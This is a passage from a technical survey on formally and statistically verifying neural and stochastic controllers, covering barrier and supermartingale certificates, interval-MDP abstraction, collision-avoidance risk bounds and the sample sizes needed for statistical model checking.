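A reachability tool needs the equations, a starting set and a horizon, and most of its other settings concern precision. Learning a certificate takes more preparation. The user has to choose a box, the network structures and a training procedure, and the verifier must be able to bound every operation in the equations, but the user needs little insight into why the controller works. If the controller changes, the old V may no longer decrease, so the user must repeat the check and often the training.

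With dL, most of the effort goes into finding the envelope and its invariant, which requires someone who understands both the physics and the logic. Tools such as CESAR can generate some envelopes automatically. A finished proof holds for whole ranges of reaction times and braking strengths, and it can be reused after the network is retrained, with only the network check repeated. Teuber and colleagues completed this check in 47 to 300 s on their own version of cruise control, in which the lead car drives at constant speed.

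The envelope also restricts what the network can do. An action outside it might be harmless, but the proof does not cover it, so an overly cautious envelope can cause a good controller to be rejected. A learned certificate adapts to the controller instead, but is hard to obtain for systems with more than a handful of state variables. The network check in VerSAILLE depends mainly on the size of the network and the complexity of the envelope. Teuber and colleagues report that few available networks are safe enough to pass it.

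## Proved probability bounds for random dynamics

Engineers often model wind or sensor error with a Gaussian distribution, which gives arbitrarily large disturbances some chance of occurring. No proof can cover all of them, and in most such models a few runs fail under any controller, so verification has to bound the probability of failure. Two kinds of method prove an upper bound without running simulations. One adapts the certificates of the previous section by limiting how much a function of the state can rise on average. The other divides the state space into cells and analyses the resulting finite model.

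### Random steps and random switches

A discrete-time stochastic system moves from state xₜ to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ), where uₜ is the control action and wₜ is a random disturbance drawn independently at each step from the same known distribution. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a Markov decision process (MDP) with continuous states and actions. In an MDP, each step combines a choice of action with a random outcome. A policy, such as a neural controller, picks the action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, every starting state has a definite probability of failure.

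A stochastic hybrid system adds randomness to a hybrid automaton, such as noise in the flow within a mode or jumps at random times. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two self-driving cars move towards the same gap in the middle lane. Each car has five continuous variables, and noise disturbs its position. One car's modes include driving straight, changing lanes, having noticed the other car, and returning to its lane. It enters the "noticed" mode after a random reaction delay, most often around 0.6 s.

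### A bound from the average

Suppose a function B of the state has three properties:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
- From every safe state x, the expected value of B after one step is at most B(x) + c, where c ≥ 0 is a constant.

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within N steps of x₀ is then at most B(x₀) + cN.

To see why, suppose each run freezes when it first becomes unsafe. The expected value of B starts at B(x₀) and rises by at most c per step, so after N steps it is at most B(x₀) + cN. Since B ≥ 1 on failed runs and B ≥ 0 on all others, the probability of failure is at most this expected value.

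If c = 0, the value of B along a frozen run is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its present value. The bound B(x₀) then holds for unlimited time. Similarly, a gambler who brings £1 to a fair game and cannot borrow has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding £10. Both bounds are instances of Ville's inequality, from which stochastic barrier functions such as B developed, according to *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

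### Why the bound can be far too high

The small two-ReLU controller used earlier halves the state at every step. Adding noise gives x⁺ = 0.5x + w, where x could be a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres. The noise w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and states with |x| ≥ 1 are unsafe.

One candidate is B = x², which is never negative and is at least 1 at unsafe states. Its expected next value is 0.25x² + 0.01, which is at most x² + 0.01, so c = 0.01. If the system starts at 0, the probability of failure within ten steps is therefore at most 0 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

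The true probability is below 10⁻¹⁵. The standard deviation of x never exceeds 0.116, so the unsafe states are more than eight standard deviations away. The bound is correct but too high by a factor of more than 10¹⁴.

Part of the error comes from the constant c. The expected value of B rises by 0.01 only at x = 0, and it falls wherever |x| is above 0.116, but the bound adds 0.01 at every step regardless. The larger part comes from the shape of B. At x = 0.5 it equals 0.25, as if a quarter of the runs from there would fail, although the next step takes nearly all of them back towards the centre. A function that stays close to zero until just before the unsafe states does much better:

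| B | c | Bound on failure in ten steps from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| x⁴ | 0.00036 | 0.0036 |
| e^(30(x² − 1)) | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻¹³ |

The last bound depends on the tails of the Gaussian distribution, which few real disturbances follow exactly. If the standard deviation were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the true probability would rise to about one in 8,000.

Cao and colleagues point out that a system with Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set usually leaves that set eventually with probability 1. A useful safety bound for such a system therefore needs a time limit, and a better choice of B would not change that here.

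Software can search for B if the dynamics are polynomial. PRoTECT, one of the tools in the 2025 competition, requires certain polynomials to be sums of squares, which are never negative. This makes the search a convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle. PRoTECT also lets the two levels of B vary. If B is at most γ at the start and at least λ in unsafe states, the bound becomes (γ + cN)/λ.

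Abate and colleagues report that PRoTECT took 1.9 s to certify a three-variable anaesthesia model as safe for 10 s with probability at least 95%. It needed a degree-6 polynomial to certify a two-variable oscillator at 80%. They also list 99.9% for three building-temperature models, but the printed details do not support these figures. In two of the models γ is larger than λ, which would make the bound useless, and in the third the starting set lies outside the state space.

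### Reaching a goal with a stated probability

A run that only has to stay safe until it reaches a goal can have a useful bound without a time limit. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for this, the reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove a probability of success of at least p, a continuous function V must satisfy:

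- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected next value is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

V is never negative, so it cannot fall by ε on average forever. Therefore, with probability 1, either the run reaches the goal or V climbs to 1/(1 − p). If V starts at 1 or less, the probability that it climbs that high is at most 1 − p, by Ville's inequality.

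In the lane example, suppose the car starts with |x| ≤ 0.5 and must reach |x| ≤ 0.2. Let V = 4x². It is at most 1 at the start and at least 4 in unsafe states, so p = 0.75. After one step, the expected value of V is x² + 0.04, which is at least 0.08 below its current value whenever the car is outside the goal. The car therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least 75%, however long it takes.

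*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) gets a sharper bound from the same kind of certificate. If the expected value of V after each step is at most γ times its current value, and V takes at least N steps to reach the unsafe level, the probability of failure is at most γᴺ(1 − p). In the example, V at least halves on average at each step outside the goal, and failure takes at least one step, so the bound on failure falls from 25% to 12.5%.

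The theorem of Žikelić and colleagues assumes that the state cannot leave the region on which V is defined. Cao and colleagues note that many systems have no such region unless it covers the whole space, and that the theorem's conclusion fails without this assumption. They suggest also requiring V to be at least 1/(1 − p) everywhere outside the region, so that leaving counts as failure.

### Checking the certificate for a neural policy

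When the policy is a neural network, V usually is too, and the learner–verifier loop from the previous section trains V. Žikelić and colleagues applied this approach to three control tasks and described it as the first to give reach-avoid guarantees over unlimited time without requiring polynomial dynamics.

The verifier has to bound an average over the noise at infinitely many states. Badings and colleagues describe how it does this:

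1. Divide the state space into small cells.
2. Divide the range of the noise into cells as well. Multiply the probability of each noise cell by the largest value that V can take after a disturbance in it, and add up the results. The sum is an upper bound on the expected next value from the centre of a state cell.
3. Check that this bound is below the smallest value of V in the cell by more than τK, where τ measures the cell's size.

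The margin τK covers the states away from the centre. K equals L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1), where L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the policy. A function's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change per unit change in its input.

The number of cells can become very large. Suppose the three constants are 10, 1 and 3, so that K = 40, and V falls by 0.1 on average. Then τ must be below 0.0025. Covering a box with sides of length 1 takes about 160,000 cells with two state variables and 400 billion with four.

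High probabilities make this worse, because V must rise from 1 in the initial states to 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe states. If the initial and unsafe states are 0.5 apart and p is 99.9999%, V must rise by almost a million, so its Lipschitz constant is at least about 2 million.

Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, so its Lipschitz constant can be as low as 28. In the lane example, V = e^(20(x² − 0.25)) proves that the car fails with probability below one in 3 million. The slope of V reaches 130 million at the edge of the safe set, while its logarithm is 20(x² − 0.25), whose slope never exceeds 40 in that set.

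The decrease condition for the logarithm is log E[exp(V⁺)] ≤ V − ε, where V now stands for the logarithm and V⁺ for its next value. This is stricter than requiring the average of V⁺ to fall, because the exponential gives more weight to bad outcomes. Badings and colleagues found that the benefit of the smaller slope outweighed this. They also computed tighter Lipschitz constants and refined the grid only where smaller cells could turn a failed check into a successful one. With these changes, they could consistently verify policies at thresholds up to 99.9999%. Their method assumes that the noise has a bounded range, so Gaussian noise would have to be truncated.

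### Certificates that track the time left

A certificate can also give a direct lower bound on the probability of success. The certificate is a function h that is at least p at the start, at most 1 in the goal and at most 0 in unsafe states. At every other state, h(x) must be at most λ times its expected next value, for some λ just below 1. If h is also bounded on the safe set, the probability of success is at least p. Cao and colleagues show that this condition does not require a region that the state cannot leave. For a single starting state, such a function exists whenever the true probability is above p.

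Finding the function is a separate problem. In a two-variable predator–prey model, using polynomials of degree 12 gave a proved bound of 90% on the success probability in about 6 s. The neural method found no valid certificate for two of the three examples, including this one, although Cao and colleagues used small networks and stopped after ten rounds. Polynomials are therefore the better choice, but they only apply when the dynamics, including the controller, are polynomial.

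*Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) uses a different function of the state for each number of steps left. A robot far from its goal has no chance of success with one step left but may have a good chance with twenty, and a single function of the state cannot express this difference. The exact probability of success follows a recursion. It is 1 in the goal, 0 in unsafe states, and 0 elsewhere when no steps remain. Otherwise, it is the expected probability after the next step, with one fewer step left.

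The certificate R(x, i) approximates this from below, where i is the number of steps left. A continuous function cannot jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of the goal, so the conditions allow errors αᵢ in the goal and unsafe sets and an additional error βᵢ at each step. If R is at least γ on the starting set with H steps left, the probability of success is at least γ − (α_H + β₁ + … + β_H). Mazouz and colleagues show that the certificate of Žikelić and colleagues is a special case of theirs, and that their own bounds are tighter than those of an earlier finite-time method. However, their method needs a separate function for every step, and their search uses polynomials, so a neural controller would first need a polynomial approximation with a known error.

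### Continuous time and training with hard constraints

In continuous time, random motion follows a stochastic differential equation, dx = f(x) dt + g(x) dW, where W is Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of adding independent Gaussian noise at every step. With one variable, the expected value of V changes at the rate

V′(x)·f(x) + ½·g(x)²·V″(x).

The second term is new. Noise raises the average of V where V curves upwards, because a push in one direction adds more than an equal push in the other removes. For dx = −x dt + 0.1 dW and V = x², the rate is −2x² + 0.01, so V falls on average only where |x| is above 0.071.

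Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024) use this rate in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* to prove that a system reaches its goal safely and then stays there with a stated probability. Their certificate is a neural network, which they train on samples and then verify cell by cell. The network must be smooth because the rate contains a second derivative, which a ReLU does not have at its kink.

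*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two stages. Its method minimises guaranteed bounds on the violations over all cells and splits the worst cells during training, as in the certified training of Shi and colleagues for Lyapunov functions. When the sum of these bounds reaches zero, the certificate is valid and needs no further check. The method also merges neighbouring cells that pass easily.

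The table compares the two methods without the requirement to stay in the goal. In these tests, the noise grew with the state, and the certificates had to prove a 95% probability of success.

| State variables | Neustroev and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 s, 92,911 cells | 14 s, 607 cells |
| 3 | out of memory | 11 min, 7,319 cells |
| 4 | – | 71 min, 61,228 cells |
| 5 | – | 32 h, 342,208 cells |

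On a pendulum with a neural controller, the new method used a fifth as many cells but took three times as long. It can also train the controller together with the certificate. Kong and colleagues did this for four systems, again at 95%. The hardest was a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft changing from near-hover to forward flight, and this model took 23 hours. All simulated runs of the four systems succeeded.

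For larger systems, Kong and colleagues check the conditions at a million randomly chosen states and adjust only the network's last layer. With ten variables, this took 94 s and gave a success probability of 99.9994%. The sampling gives confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹ that the conditions hold on all but 0.013% of the state space, but the success probability follows only if they also hold on the rest. In ten dimensions, a cube 41% as wide as the state space in every direction fills about 0.013% of the space's volume, and a region that size could easily contain a route to failure.

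### Replacing the state space with a finite model

Finite abstraction computes probabilities without a certificate. The tool divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as one state of a finite model. It then needs the probability of moving from each cell to every other cell.

That probability depends on where in the cell the state is. In the lane example, a car in the cell from 0.1 to 0.3 has a 30% chance of being in the same cell after one step if it starts at 0.1, and a 62% chance if it starts at 0.3. The finite model therefore stores the interval from 0.30 to 0.62. A model with such intervals in place of exact probabilities is an interval MDP.

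The tool bounds the probability of failure by using the worst and best probabilities that the intervals allow. Suppose a cell leads to failure with probability 0.1 to 0.3, to a risky cell with 0.2 to 0.5, and to a harmless cell with 0.4 to 0.6. The risky cell later leads to failure with probability 0.2. In the worst case, failure has its maximum of 0.3 and the harmless cell its minimum of 0.4, which leaves 0.3 for the risky cell. The total probability of failure is then 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. In the best case, failure has its minimum of 0.1 and the harmless cell its maximum of 0.6, which again leaves 0.3 for the risky cell and gives a total of 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16. The true value therefore lies between 0.16 and 0.36.

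The tool starts with a failure probability of 1 in unsafe cells and 0 elsewhere, then repeats this calculation for all cells. After N rounds, it has bounds on the probability of failure within N steps. If the controller is not fixed, the tool can also choose the best action in each cell.

Smaller cells give narrower intervals, but the table of transitions grows with the square of the number of cells. In the 2025 competition, the tool IMPaCT divided a three-variable vehicle model into 7,938 cells, with 30 possible actions. The transition bounds alone took 7.4 gigabytes.

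### Bounding the risk of collision-avoidance networks

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) is an early demonstration with neural controllers. It analyses the VerticalCAS networks, but assigns probabilities to the pilot's responses instead of allowing for the worst ones. After most advisories, the pilot accelerates in the advised direction 80% of the time and in the opposite direction 20%, with a delay of one second. The intruder accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all with equal probability.

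The first step used the network verifier ReluVal to find which advisories each network could give within each cell. The method split every cell with more than one possible advisory until it reached a minimum size. Most of the small cells lay along the boundaries between advisories. Checking a cell's corners first often made a call to ReluVal unnecessary. This step took 11 minutes, compared with an estimated 4.4 hours on a uniform grid.

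The second step computed an upper bound P(c) on the probability of a near collision from each cell c:

P(c) = max over advisories a of Σᵢ pᵢ · max over cells c′ of P(c′),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, and c′ ranges over the cells that this combination can lead to. Both maxima are pessimistic. The first assumes that the network gives the worst advisory it could give anywhere in the cell, and the second that the aircraft always end up in the worst cell within reach.

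These assumptions made the first bound useless. It was 1.0 on a simplified problem in which the intruder always starts by descending at 90 ft/s. Katz and colleagues then also split cells during the computation, wherever the possible next cells had very different values of P.

| Largest difference allowed without splitting | Cells | Bound on near collision |
|---|---|---|
| no splitting | 340,000 | 1.0 |
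| 0.5 | 690,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 0.0305 |

The bound fell to 0.0268 when the method also split cells whose possible advisories carried different risks. This required 12 million cells, compared with 236 million for a uniform grid at the finest resolution.

The full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. With 40 s left until the aircraft are close horizontally, the probability of a near collision is at most 0.0605 from any starting state. The bound reaches this value in a case where both aircraft are descending steeply and the intruder is about 660 ft below. If both are in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. Simulations gave only slightly lower probabilities, so the pessimistic assumptions add little to the bound.

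The 6% risk, which may seem high for a safety system, applies to the worst starting state and to pilots who often do the opposite of what the system advises. The analysis also exposed a programming error in how the networks had been generated. Katz and colleagues expect the method to work only for controllers with few inputs, not for those that process images.

### The state of the tools in 2025

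None of the 2025 results in the competition's stochastic category involved a neural controller. Most of the tools built their own controller, which is easier to analyse, so their results indicate how hard the random dynamics are on their own. The table shows results from IntervalMDP.jl. The gap is the average difference between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success, in percentage points.

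| Model | Variables | Cells | Average lower bound | Average gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot | 2 | 1,681 | 99.98% | 0.02 | 20 s |
| Oscillator | 2 | 2,500 | 29% | 64 | 21 s |
| Anaesthesia | 3 | 4,800 | 34% | 66 | 1 s |
| Building | 4 | 1,225 | 6% | 25 | 0.2 s |
| Building | 7 | 4.9 million | below 10⁻⁸% | over 99.99 | 2.2 h |
| Vehicle | 7 | 157,500 | 0% | – | 31 h |

Only the robot's bounds are tight. The robot has unlimited time and can cross half of the space in one step. The bounds for the seven-variable building are almost uninformative, since they allow a probability of success anywhere between about 0 and 1. The vehicle's bounds are loose because no cell fitted entirely inside the goal, so no cell could count as having reached it.

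Reducing the number of variables first can help much more than using a finer grid. SySCoRe replaces a linear model with a smaller one and bounds how far the two can differ. It reduced the seven-variable building model to two variables and proved a success probability of up to 97.3%, depending on the starting state, in 71 s. IntervalMDP.jl may have solved a different problem, because Abate and colleagues note confusion about which equations the implementations should use.

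Some stochastic hybrid systems can be analysed without a grid. When only a few quantities are random, such as how long it rains, hpnmg computes which values of those quantities lead to the event of interest and integrates their probability. For a sewage plant with a buffer of 34 million litres, it put the probability of a rare event at 1.54 × 10⁻⁴, with an estimated error of 3 × 10⁻⁸. ProbReach computed an upper bound of 1.48 × 10⁻⁴. The hpnmg result exceeds this bound by more than its estimated error, so at least one tool has an error or the two versions of the model differ.

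## Statistical model checking: how many simulations prove what

Proved bounds on a probability become looser, or take far more computation, as the number of state variables grows. Statistical model checking (SMC) avoids this problem by testing random runs of the system instead of covering the state space. A model with three hundred variables needs no more runs than one with three, although each run may take longer. But the answer always has some chance of being wrong.

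### A method that needs only a simulator

For the cruise control problem, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a distribution for everything uncertain. For example, all starts in the four-dimensional box might be equally likely.
2. Draw a start at random and simulate 5 s of driving.
3. Check the requirement. The run passes if its robustness value is at least zero.
4. Repeat with independent draws, and count the passes and failures.
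5. From the counts, estimate the probability of failure or decide whether it is below a limit, with a stated bound on the chance of error.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), Younes and Simmons introduced statistical model checking for systems whose random timing was too complex for exact algorithms. Their method decides whether a probability is above a threshold. *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), estimates the probability itself from a number of runs fixed in advance. In the same year, Sen, Viswanathan and Agha studied systems already in service, where engineers have recordings but cannot start new runs.

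These methods treat the system as a black box. *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) lists three conditions: the runs must follow a well-defined probability distribution, each run and the check on it must end in finite time, and a policy must make any choices the model leaves open. A neural controller meets the last condition because it outputs one action for each input. Its size affects only the time per run.

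The tool of Hérault and colleagues stores one run at a time, so it needs very little memory. They compared it with PRISM, which computes probabilities from the full model, on a standard problem in which processes compete for shared resources. With 3 processes, PRISM took 0.4 s and the sampling tool took 35 s. With 25 processes, the model had about 10²⁴ states, and PRISM took 41 minutes while the sampling tool took 9. PRISM ran out of memory at 30 processes, but the sampling tool handled 100 processes in 2.3 hours.

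### Estimating a probability to within one percentage point

Suppose a fraction p̂ of k runs fail and the true probability of failure is p. The user chooses an error tolerance ε and a confidence 1 − δ, and wants p̂ to be within ε of p with at least that confidence. Okamoto proved in 1959 that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2kε²). The same limit holds for an error in the other direction, so the total chance of a large error is at most 2e^(−2kε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

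k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is ln 40 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many runs, about the same increase as raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999%. Hérault and colleagues used a weaker form of the bound, which requires eight times as many runs as Okamoto's.

Okamoto's formula gives the same number whether the system fails half the time or almost never. The Clopper–Pearson interval is computed from the observed number of failures, using the exact distribution of that number. If 10 runs out of 1,000 fail, the upper end of the 95% interval is the failure probability at which 10 or fewer failures would have only a 2.5% chance. The lower end is the probability at which 10 or more would have a 2.5% chance. The resulting interval is 0.48% to 1.83%, whereas Okamoto's bound gives 1% plus or minus 4.3 percentage points.

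*What Are the Odds?* (2024) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval is widest when half the runs fail, so a user can calculate in advance how many runs are enough in the worst case. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) put this number at 9,701 for ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, about half the number Okamoto's bound requires. If none of the 9,701 runs fails, the interval extends only from 0 to 0.038%. Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson and advise against using Okamoto's bound for probabilities.

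### When every run passes

A good controller may pass every simulation, and the calculation is then simple. If the true probability of failure is at least ε, each run passes with probability at most 1 − ε, so n independent runs all pass with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is no more than δ if

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, n is 459. After 459 runs without a failure, an engineer can state with 99% confidence that the system fails at most 1% of the time. This means that a system that fails more often has less than a 1% chance of passing all 459 runs. It does not mean that this particular system has a 99% probability of failing at most 1% of the time, because that probability also depends on what share of the systems engineers test are bad.

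| Claim, at 99% confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| Fails at most 1 time in 100 | 459 |
| Fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| Fails at most 1 time in 10,000 | 46,050 |
| Fails at most 1 time in a million | about 4.6 million |

The last row shows why very small probabilities need other techniques, which the next section covers.

For cruise control, 459 runs without a violation would show that the network breaks the distance rule from at most 1% of the starting box by volume. The controller imagined earlier fails only in one corner of the box, which is one run in 10,000 on average, so it would pass all 459 runs with probability 95.5%. The reachability tools in the 2026 competition proved in 0.12 to 3.2 s that the network has no such corner, so for this problem a proof is stronger than sampling and quick to compute.

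Sampling is more useful where the proofs fail. On the CartPole benchmark, the only successful proof covered 2.6% of the starting set, while random runs can sample the whole set. Kresse and colleagues' original obstacle-avoidance controller had no violations in the 1,000 runs reported earlier. If those runs were independent, the same formula gives a failure probability of at most 0.46% at 99% confidence. That bound is compatible with the rare danger that the reachability analysis may have found.

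Legay and Viswanathan (2009), in *Simulation + Hypothesis Testing for Solving the Probabilistic Model Checking Problem*, apply SMC to a circuit that converts analogue signals to digital. They modelled it in the simulation program Simulink and fed it random inputs of limited amplitude. Their runs had 24,000 steps, while an earlier formal analysis covered 31. Simulation also let them check a requirement that is hard to express in a proof, by comparing the low-frequency content of each run's input and output. One of the circuit's internal signals saturated at input amplitudes of 0.3 and above, but the conversion still worked up to 0.8.

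Legay and Viswanathan state that at amplitudes from 0.3 to 0.8 both things happen "with probability 1". The evidence is 688 runs at each end of that range. That is the number of runs without a failure needed to show, with 99.9% confidence, that the probability of failure is at most 1%, so the data support only a probability of at least 99%.

### Wald's sequential test

Often we only need to know whether a probability is above or below a threshold. With Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Younes and Simmons introduced to verification, we check the evidence after every run and stop as soon as it is strong enough to decide.

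Suppose a controller should pass at least 95% of runs. No finite number of runs can reliably distinguish 95% from 94.99%, so the user chooses two values on either side of the threshold, here p₀ = 0.96 and p₁ = 0.94. The test must have at most a 1% chance of rejecting a controller whose true pass probability is 96% or more, and at most a 1% chance of accepting one whose probability is 94% or less. Either answer is acceptable between the two values, a range called the indifference region.

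The test keeps a ratio W, which compares how probable the results so far would be at 94% with how probable they would be at 96%. W starts at 1 and changes with every run:

- A pass multiplies W by 0.94/0.96, or about 0.979.
- A failure multiplies W by 0.06/0.04, or 1.5.
- If W falls to 1/99, the test accepts the controller.
- If W rises to 99, the test rejects it.

The limits come from the two error rates, since 99 is 0.99/0.01. With no failures, W falls to 1/99 after 219 runs. Each failure offsets about 19 passes, so a controller with three failures needs about 276 passes to be accepted. The test rejects a controller after twelve failures in a row.

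The number of runs depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold. Wald's approximate formula gives these averages:

| True probability of passing | Average number of runs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 219 |
| 99% | 270 |
| 97% | 560 |
| 96% | 1,130 |
| 95% | 2,400 |
| 94% | 990 |
| 90% | 210 |

A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 2,500 runs, whatever the true probability is. The sequential test usually needs far fewer, but when the true probability is near 95%, a single test can need well over 2,500.

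Wald's limits are approximate. Legay and Viswanathan note that each true error rate can slightly exceed its target, here reaching at most 1.01%, but that the sum of the two rates cannot exceed the sum of the targets. In their experiments, narrowing the indifference region from 0.1 to 0.01 increased the number of runs from 55 to 627, while reducing the error rates from 1% to one in ten billion increased it only from 335 to 1,467.

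The region's width is therefore the important engineering decision. If 94% would be unacceptable, the user should move the whole region upwards, for example to p₀ = 0.97 and p₁ = 0.95, so that the test limits the chance of accepting any controller below 95%.

Reijsbergen and colleagues show that every test has a weakness when the true probability is close to the threshold. Wald's test may exceed its stated error rates. A test based on a confidence interval may give no answer, because the interval contains the threshold. A third group of tests always reaches a conclusion and keeps to its error rate, but the number of runs grows without limit as the probability approaches the threshold.

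### Starting from a prior distribution

The methods so far treat the probability of passing as a fixed, unknown number. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2013) describes it with a probability distribution and updates that distribution after each run. The distribution before any runs, called the prior, is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, which is uniform when a = b = 1. After x passes in n runs, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is a Beta distribution with parameters a + x and b + n − x. Its mean, (a + x)/(a + b + n), is the estimate of the probability of passing.

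The case study by Zuliani and colleagues is a Simulink model of a fuel controller for a petrol engine. The controller uses several sensors to keep the ratio of air to fuel near 14.6. It compensates with extra fuel if one sensor fails and shuts the engine down if two or more fail. The researchers added random faults, each lasting one second, to the sensors for exhaust oxygen, engine speed and intake pressure. The requirement is that the fuel flow must not stay at zero for any full second that starts within the first 100 s.

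Sampling continued until an interval extending 0.01 on either side of the estimate contained at least 99% of the posterior. Near 0 or 1, the interval shifts to stay between 0 and 1.

| Average time between faults in the three sensors | Estimated probability of passing | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 and 8 s | 35.6% | 15,205 |
| 10, 8 and 9 s | 85.3% | 8,331 |
| 20, 10 and 20 s | 98.4% | 1,121 |
| 30, 30 and 30 s | 99.6% | 227 |

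Okamoto's formula requires 26,492 runs for the same tolerance and confidence. Zuliani and colleagues compare their results with 23,026 runs because they use a version of the formula that bounds the error in only one direction. In the last row, every run passed, since (227 + 1)/(227 + 2) is 99.56%. The zero-failure formula requires 228 runs without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 2%. The last row therefore needs far fewer runs mainly because none failed, and a method without a prior can also take advantage of that.

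Zuliani and colleagues also test whether a probability is above a threshold. Their test computes the Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the results are if the true value is above the threshold than if it is below, averaging over the prior on each side. The test, which has no indifference region, stops when this factor exceeds 1,000 or falls below 1/1,000, and they prove that the probability of error is then at most one in 1,000. The longest test took 1,626 runs and 67 minutes, including about one second for the statistical calculation.

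One objection is that the choice of prior is subjective. Zuliani and colleagues reply that simulations take little computation, that a uniform prior works well in practice, and that enough data will outweigh any reasonable prior. The exception is a prior that gives some values zero probability, because no amount of data can raise that probability above zero.

Their reply is less convincing when the test stops early. With faults every 30 s, the test stopped after 239 runs, with the conclusion that the probability of passing was above 99%. All 239 runs must have passed, because a single failure would have kept the Bayes factor below 1,000 at that point. But a system that passes just under 99% of the time has a 9% chance of 239 straight passes. The error bound of one in 1,000 is an average over the prior, and under a uniform prior, most systems below 99% are far below it. Keeping the error to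 one in 1,000 for every system below 99% would require 688 straight passes.

In one test by Zuliani and colleagues, a more concentrated prior reduced the number of runs from 710 to 255. However, they obtained that prior by first estimating the same probability, and the 255 runs do not include those used for that estimate.

### Why stopping at a narrow interval is unsound

Budde and colleagues call an SMC method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level requires, whatever the true value is. Of ten surveyed tools that let the user specify the width of the interval for a probability, only two used a sound method by default, and both used Okamoto's bound. When the user instead fixed the number of runs, five of eight tools were sound.

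Many of the others use the normal interval from introductory statistics, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k) for 95% confidence. It relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees the right coverage only as the number of runs goes to infinity. If no run fails, p̂ and the interval's width are both zero, which would mean that failure is impossible. But a system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of passing 500 in a row, and the 95% interval would then exclude the true failure probability.

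A second problem is that the Clopper–Pearson interval is sound when the number of runs is fixed in advance, but not when a tool recomputes it after every run and stops once it is narrow enough. The width depends on the results, so the tool tends to stop when the results happen to make the interval narrow.

Extending a test after a failure raises its error rate. To show a failure probability of at most 1% at 99% confidence, an engineer could plan for 459 runs with no failures, 662 runs with at most one, or 838 runs with at most two. Used alone, each plan has just under a 1% chance of accepting a system that fails in 1% of runs. But if the engineer starts with the first plan, switches to the second after one failure, and switches to the third after another, the chance of accepting that system is 2.0%, twice the stated error rate.

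Checking the results more often during sampling makes a wrong conclusion more likely. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) explain this with the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that the estimate will almost certainly leave the usual margin of error around the true value again and again, however long sampling continues. Anyone who keeps sampling until the data look right will eventually get the answer they want. Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most earlier SMC methods for Markov decision processes, including the published proofs of correctness. Those methods drew samples, computed intervals at full confidence, and drew more samples if the intervals were too wide.

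The simplest sound alternative is to fix the number of runs in advance, as with the 9,701 above. A two-stage method first uses part of the allowed error for a rough estimate. Suppose the user wants an estimate within 0.01 at 95% confidence and uses half of the 5% allowed error to show that the failure probability is below 5%. About 2,500 further runs are then enough. Wald's test is designed for checking the results after every run, but it only answers a yes-or-no question.

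A confidence sequence produces a new interval after each run, and with the stated confidence all of these intervals contain the true value. The user can therefore check the result after every run and stop at any time, for any reason. Each interval is wider than one designed for the same number of runs fixed in advance. Kueffner and colleagues studied a setting in which a tool estimates many transition probabilities and decides where to sample next. Their methods needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best tool.

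### Average costs

Engineers may also want to estimate an average, such as the energy a controller uses per trip. SMC researchers call these averages expected rewards, even when lower values are better. They are harder to estimate than probabilities because a single run can add an enormous amount to the total, whereas it can add at most 1 to a failure count.

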